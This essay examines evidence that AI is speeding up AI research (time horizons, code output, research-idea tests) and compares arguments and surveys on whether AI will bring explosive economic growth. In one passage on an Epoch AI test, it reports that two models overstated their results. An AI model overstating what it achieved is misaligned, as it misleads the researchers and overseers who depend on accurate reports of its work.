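If AI research is the cause of a twofold speed-up, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from both training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of it, and compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double total progress, algorithms must then improve three times as fast:

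0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally and compute for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a two- to three-fold speed-up in algorithmic progress, which requires four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally. But the calculation assumes that AI assistance caused the whole speed-up. If new training methods caused part of it, the required gain would be smaller.

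Counts of code suggest a smaller but still large effect. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming that a line of code is as useful as it was before. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR agree.

A controlled trial would be more convincing, but developers now use AI so heavily that one is hard to run. When METR (2026) tried to compare developers working with and without AI, many refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. Their absence probably lowered the estimated benefit. Some of the remaining developers used several AI agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure.

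AI has done less well at producing new research ideas. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method. The test covered a single problem, so the percentages are weak evidence about AI research in general.

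METR's November update also included work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI could still speed up research a lot despite these failures, because people can choose the ideas and leave much of the coding and testing to AI. The time people need to choose ideas would then limit any further acceleration.

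### Tests that run out and scales that bend

A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they solve most of it. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on its existing tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress.

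Adding harder tasks makes it possible to compare models again but can change the measured trend. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The longest tasks are the hardest to calibrate. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

Even with perfect measurements of AI progress, researchers would still have to choose a scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than advancing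 from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

An invented example shows the effect on a trend. A model's horizon doubles every six months, and its ability is measured on a scale where each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given task by the same factor. Each doubling up to 32 minutes takes a quarter of a point of extra ability, and each later doubling takes a full point.

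| Month | Time horizon | Ability | Gain in ability over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes | 0 | – |
| 6 | 8 minutes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 16 minutes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 18 | 32 minutes | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24 | 64 minutes | 1.75 | 1 |
| 30 | 128 minutes | 2.75 | 1 |
| 36 | 256 minutes | 3.75 | 1 |

The horizon doubles every six months throughout, but ability rises four times as fast after month 18. If ability had kept rising by a quarter of a point every six months, the horizon's doubling time would have lengthened to two years.

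This correction strengthens the case for a real acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about 50 minutes in February 2025, which is 3.6 doublings in 23 months. The horizon then doubled another 5.6 times in about 20 months, reaching a 40-hour week by late 2026. Most of the earlier rise was in the range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. The later rise was faster and, if difficulty keeps increasing with length, harder to achieve.

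A formal test for acceleration also has to suit the scale. Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, proposes looking for a positive third derivative, meaning that the yearly gain is rising by ever larger amounts. Ordinary exponential growth passes this test. If y = e^(kt), the third derivative is k³y, which is always positive when k is. Orban accepts that shrinking doubling times require a stronger condition. The percentage growth rate of y rises only if

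y × (second derivative of y) > (first derivative of y)²

and for an exponential the two sides are equal.

Orban tested the detector only on simulated data. With the noisiest data, it found 85% of the jolts and raised false alarms in 15% of the series without one. If ten series in a hundred contained a jolt, it would detect 8.5 of them on average and raise 13.5 false alarms, so most alarms would be false.

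Combining companies' revenues can also create an acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total increased.

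### AI beside the productivity figures

Productivity statistics show no comparable acceleration. American TFP growth roughly halved in 2025, while the time horizon of leading AI models grew several-fold. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow more slowly in 2026 than it did in the 2010s. Rapid gains on AI benchmarks have not yet brought unusually fast economic growth, but they may still do so, since steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity.

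After 1985, the time computing per dollar took to double fell from 3.2 years to 0.9 and stayed near one year for two decades, but American productivity growth picked up for only about ten of those years. A twofold speed-up in AI since 2024 or 2025 is smaller than the speed-up in computing and has lasted a tenth as long, so by itself it is weak evidence that technology as a whole is accelerating.

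The cause of the AI speed-up matters more than its size. If it was a one-time gain from reasoning training, there is little reason to expect another doubling. If it came mainly from better AI helping with AI research, the next generation of models should speed up research further, unless ideas become harder to find at the same pace. Capability scores would then rise faster in 2027 than in 2026, even after adjusting for any increase in compute.

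## From the historical record to forecasts of transformative change

Faster progress in AI would matter most if it changed the growth of the whole economy, and some forecasters define their terms by that growth. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra defined it as AI that makes gross world product (GWP) grow by about 20–30% a year. Davidson calls growth above 30% a year "explosive".

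Growth of about 30% a year would be comparable to the change during the Industrial Revolution, if that change is measured as a multiple. By Roodman's figures, gross world product grew by 0.19% a year in 1500–1700 and by 2.1% a year in 1870–1913, an elevenfold rise. The same multiple would raise today's 3% to 33%, but the earlier rise took about two centuries.

### What the growth rates mean

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Increase over 10 years | Increase over 25 years |
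|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold | 11-fold |
| 22% | 3.5 years | 7.3-fold | 144-fold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold | 706-fold |

If a normal century brings growth of 2% a year, "a century of progress in a decade" means growth of 22% a year, the rate needed to multiply income by 1.02^100, or about 7.2, in ten years. If a normal century instead brings 1% a year, close to the recent growth of American TFP, the phrase means only about 10% a year.

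In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend starting from levels for this reason. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year, though it sounds dramatic. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

### Five arguments from the record

Each of the main arguments combines a fact about the past with an assumption that carries it into the future.

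| Argument | Premise from the record | Further premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Over 10,000 years, growth sped up as the economy got larger | The same feedback still works, or AI will restore it | Growth will explode, probably this century |
| Regime change | The growth rate has jumped before | Nothing we know prevents another jump | An explosion cannot be ruled out |
| Limits | The economy now grows by a few per cent a year | Growth at that rate cannot last for many millennia | Our period is unusual |
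| Steady frontier | Income in the leading country grew by about 2% a year through every new technology | AI resembles those technologies | Growth will stay near 2% |
| Past peak | World growth was fastest in the 1960s | The causes of the decline will persist | Growth will stay below its peak |

### Acceleration

Roodman's fitted curve and Hanson's sequence of eras both lead to forecasts of explosive growth. Davidson makes a simpler argument from Roodman's data. Growth in gross world product first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a third might take only a few decades and bring growth to 30% a year.

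That extrapolation would have failed if someone had made it in 1900. If the next tenfold increase in the growth rate had been shorter by the same proportion, it would have taken about 40 years and growth would have reached 30% in the 1940s, but growth is still about 3%.

The best reply to the acceleration argument is that the feedback worked through population growth, which no longer rises with output. Davidson accepts this, so his case for explosive growth depends on AI taking the place of additional people, and the forecast depends mainly on what AI can do. The ancient figures are poor, and even accurate ones would show only that such feedback has produced acceleration before.

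### Regime change

Davidson also describes an "ignorance story", in which economists should not rule out another large rise in growth because growth has risen greatly before and they do not fully understand why. This argument needs far less evidence than the claim that growth has accelerated smoothly. The Industrial Revolution is enough to support it, since nobody disputes that growth rose then.

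Holden Karnofsky uses this argument as a fallback in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He judges that the data fit continuous acceleration reasonably well but ambiguously. If better data ruled that out, he thinks a series of separate eras would still make an explosion plausible. He quotes a calculation by Hanson in which output in the next era doubles only every two years and the era lasts for twenty doublings, more than any era so far. That era would still end after forty years, with output a million times larger. Karnofsky concedes that there is no strong reason to expect the eras to follow a pattern.

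The weakness of this argument is that "cannot be ruled out" is compatible with almost any probability. In Philippon's model of American and British productivity, the chance that a new general-purpose technology changes the trend is 0.5–1% a year, or a cumulative 31–52% by 2100. But the largest such change in his record brought productivity growth of about 4% a year, which then faded. Another change in trend is therefore quite likely on his figures, but one that brings 30% growth would have no precedent.

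### Limits

Karnofsky also argues that present growth cannot last. At 2% a year, output grows about sevenfold in a century and 400-million-fold in a thousand years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times today's level, which is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Even if people keep finding ways to get more value from each atom, they are unlikely to get many times the value of today's world economy from each one. Growth as fast as today's can therefore last for only a short part of human history.

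This is the most secure of the five arguments, because it relies only on arithmetic and a finite supply of matter. But it implies little about the present century. Growth could end in a burst that soon reaches physical limits, in a collapse, or in a fade over thousands of years. If output rose every year by a fixed amount equal to 2% of today's level, it would be only 165 times as high after 8,200 years. American TFP has risen in roughly equal steps since 1947, so a long fade is a serious possibility.

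### A steady frontier

The standard economic view is based on growth in the leading economies since the late nineteenth century. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since then, through every new technology, so AI may simply keep growth at that rate. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organizations adapt slowly even when inventions come quickly.

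This argument uses the best data of the five, including data on several technologies that people at the time considered revolutionary. But the theory behind the forecasts is weaker than the data. Davidson examined studies that project GWP to 2100 and found that most simply assume technology will advance at a constant rate. In models that do explain steady growth, it depends on the number of researchers continuing to grow, which may not happen.

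The best reply is that every earlier technology left people doing essential work, including nearly all research. A machine that could do that work too would be unprecedented, so steady growth through electricity and computing would be poor evidence of its effects, unless a few tasks that only people can do held back the rest.

### A past peak

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that growth has already peaked. World output grew by 5.0% a year in the 1960s and has grown more slowly in every decade since. In his view, human thinking is only one of many bottlenecks, alongside energy, manufacturing and scientific instruments. Machines already do much of the work of developing technology, so he expects AI that surpasses people at thinking to continue existing trends instead of breaking them.

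The slowdown is recent and well measured, so this argument is stronger than any that relies on ancient data. But about half of the decline came from slower population growth, which would matter less if AI could substitute for additional people.

Vinding also points to technologies that are close to their physical limits, such as electric motors, which are often about 90% efficient. Other technologies are far from their limits. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, an ideal heat pump would deliver almost 30 units of heat for each unit of electricity, while real ones deliver about four. A typical field turns only about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food. These gaps leave room for progress, though they do not show that it would be fast.

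### How the reference period decides the forecast

These forecasts disagree mostly because they extend different parts of the past, and they could disagree even if all the data were accurate. Extending the trend in world output since 1960 suggests that growth will slow. Extending American income per person since 1870 suggests steady growth of 2% a year, and extending world output since 10,000 BCE suggests that output will become infinite around 2047.

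The two records cover different periods and also measure different things. The steady 2% is growth in income per person in one leading country, while the ten-thousand-year record is total world output, which also grows as population rises and poorer countries catch up. Using world output for both periods reduces the conflict but does not remove it, because world output has grown by roughly 3–5% a year since 1950, with no upward trend.

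Davidson uses both records, favouring the recent one for the near future because it is better measured and giving the longer one more weight as he looks further ahead. This is reasonable if one knows nothing about what drives growth, but a long record is a good guide to the distant future only if the forces behind it still operate, and the link from output to population has broken. The choice of period is therefore partly a judgement about whether AI can replace people in production and research. A forecaster who thinks it can has reason to use the long record, and should otherwise prefer the recent one.

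The average is also a poor summary of a forecast that combines slow growth with much faster growth. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to 25 years of 2% growth and a 20% chance to 25 years of 30% growth. The median outcome is an economy 1.6 times as large as today's, while the average is about 140 times as large. A survey that reports only medians would not show the 20% chance of 30% growth.

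### What economists, AI experts and forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports how several groups answered the same questions about the American economy between October 2025 and February 2026. The groups included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, and 38 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. They forecast growth first according to their overall views and then assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly GDP growth.

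| Group | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups' forecasts are similar, and even the AI experts' highest median is far below explosive growth. Economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at 14%. Their typical 80% range for growth in that scenario was 1% to 7% a year in 2045–49. Their overall growth forecast of 2.5% is higher than most official and private forecasts, which are near 2%.

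According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mention shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs.

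Researchers disagree about why forecasts differ. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap mainly to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any intellectual task), while most economists do not. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because of what they think highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon they expect it. Both findings can be right, because O'Neill and colleagues compare published studies, which make different assumptions about AI, whereas Karger and colleagues' survey asked everyone to imagine the same AI.

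### Forecasts from models

Published studies differ far more than the survey medians do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of AI's effect on yearly growth ranging from 0.07 to about 30 percentage points.

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the lowest figure in 2024. He assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that this would cut labour costs in the affected tasks by 27%. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so the gain in TFP is

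0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7% over ten years

Acemoglu's estimate depends on what AI could do at the time, but better AI alone would not make growth explosive. If AI affected 60% of tasks and firms automated all of them with the same savings, the gain would be about 9% over ten years, or 0.9 percentage points a year. Forecasts of explosive growth also include AI that speeds up research and output that pays for ever more machines, both of which Acemoglu leaves out.

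Epoch AI's GATE model includes both. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents it as a way to bring the views of economists and people who work on AI closer together. With its standard settings, the model predicts growth of 30% a year by 2035. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect growth that fast so soon, and Cunningham quotes him citing uncertainty about the model itself. The model also implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a fifth of world output. But Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending by only $500 billion from its 2026 level. Either investors are missing an enormous opportunity or the model exaggerates the returns.

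AI could have a large effect on society even if its effect on growth is small. In July 2026 Acemoglu was among more than 200 people who signed an open letter warning of an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). He may have raised his growth forecast since 2024, but signing the letter is also compatible with a low forecast, because AI could change who works and who gets the income without greatly raising total income.

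### Forecasts from inside the AI industry

The boldest forecasts come from prominent people at AI companies and are not typical of the AI experts surveyed. Moll and Imas report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner has written that growth could reach 30% or more within a decade. One Anthropic researcher advises people to plan for years in the 2030s when the economy doubles. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* expected economists to find a projection of 10% growth by 2035 absurdly high and AI researchers to find it absurdly low.

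Anthropic's economists published scenarios to 2030 without attaching probabilities to them. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that American GDP ends up 1.6% larger than it would be without AI in the "modest" scenario, 8.3% larger in the "substantial" one and 32% larger in the "extreme" one. These gains imply average growth of about 2.4%, 4% and 9% a year over four years, compared with 2% without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and unemployment approaches 12%. The model leaves out recessions, political opposition and advances in robotics.

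Moll and Imas accept that AI capabilities are exploding but consider growth of 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10–15 years. They argue that growth will reach double digits only if AI spreads quickly through the whole economy and automates research, people keep spending heavily on whatever it automates, firms find buyers and invest enough, and cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain. They have bet that growth in American income per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a weak test of their baseline, because they would win it even if growth reached 12%.

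### How forecasts of AI capability have fared

Recent forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

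In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

The largest error concerned mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

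Todd attributes his early errors partly to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He had often chosen a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters on the site Metaculus have also come to expect faster progress. O'Neill and colleagues report that the site's median date for the first general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026.

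Optimists look less accurate in a list of prominent individual predictions. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would surpass any human's intelligence by the end of 2025. The sample is tiny, and the site selects the most prominent predictions. It also counts any missed deadline as a failure, whereas Todd found that company leaders' six-month forecasts tended to come true within six to 18 months.

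### How growth forecasts have fared

Forecasters who were more accurate about AI have not necessarily been more accurate about growth. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Even superforecasters, who did worst at predicting AI capabilities, were right about the economy. But this prediction was easy, and it is weak evidence about future growth because it was shared by people who expect 2% growth indefinitely and many who expect explosive growth in the 2030s.

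Older forecasts of acceleration were bolder and have done badly. World growth has fallen well short of what Hanson's preferred model predicted, and when Roodman added newer data, his projected date for infinite output moved sixteen years further into the future. These failures are stronger evidence against extrapolating past growth curves than against forecasts in which growth rises only after AI has automated most work.

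Economists' forecasts of modest growth under rapid AI progress are also untested, because AI does not yet meet the survey's conditions. The survey's "moderate" scenario for 2030 includes AI that can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, as reliably and cheaply as a person. The best models can already complete software tasks of about that length, but only about half the time.

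Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind Anthropic's scenarios, thinks the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, according to Brown. But the early signs may be hard to read, since growth of 2.5% in 2027 would fit the economists' median forecast, Anthropic's modest scenario, and the start of a boom that builds slowly. A recession could also obscure the trend, and the macroeconomists in Econbrowser's report consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next one.
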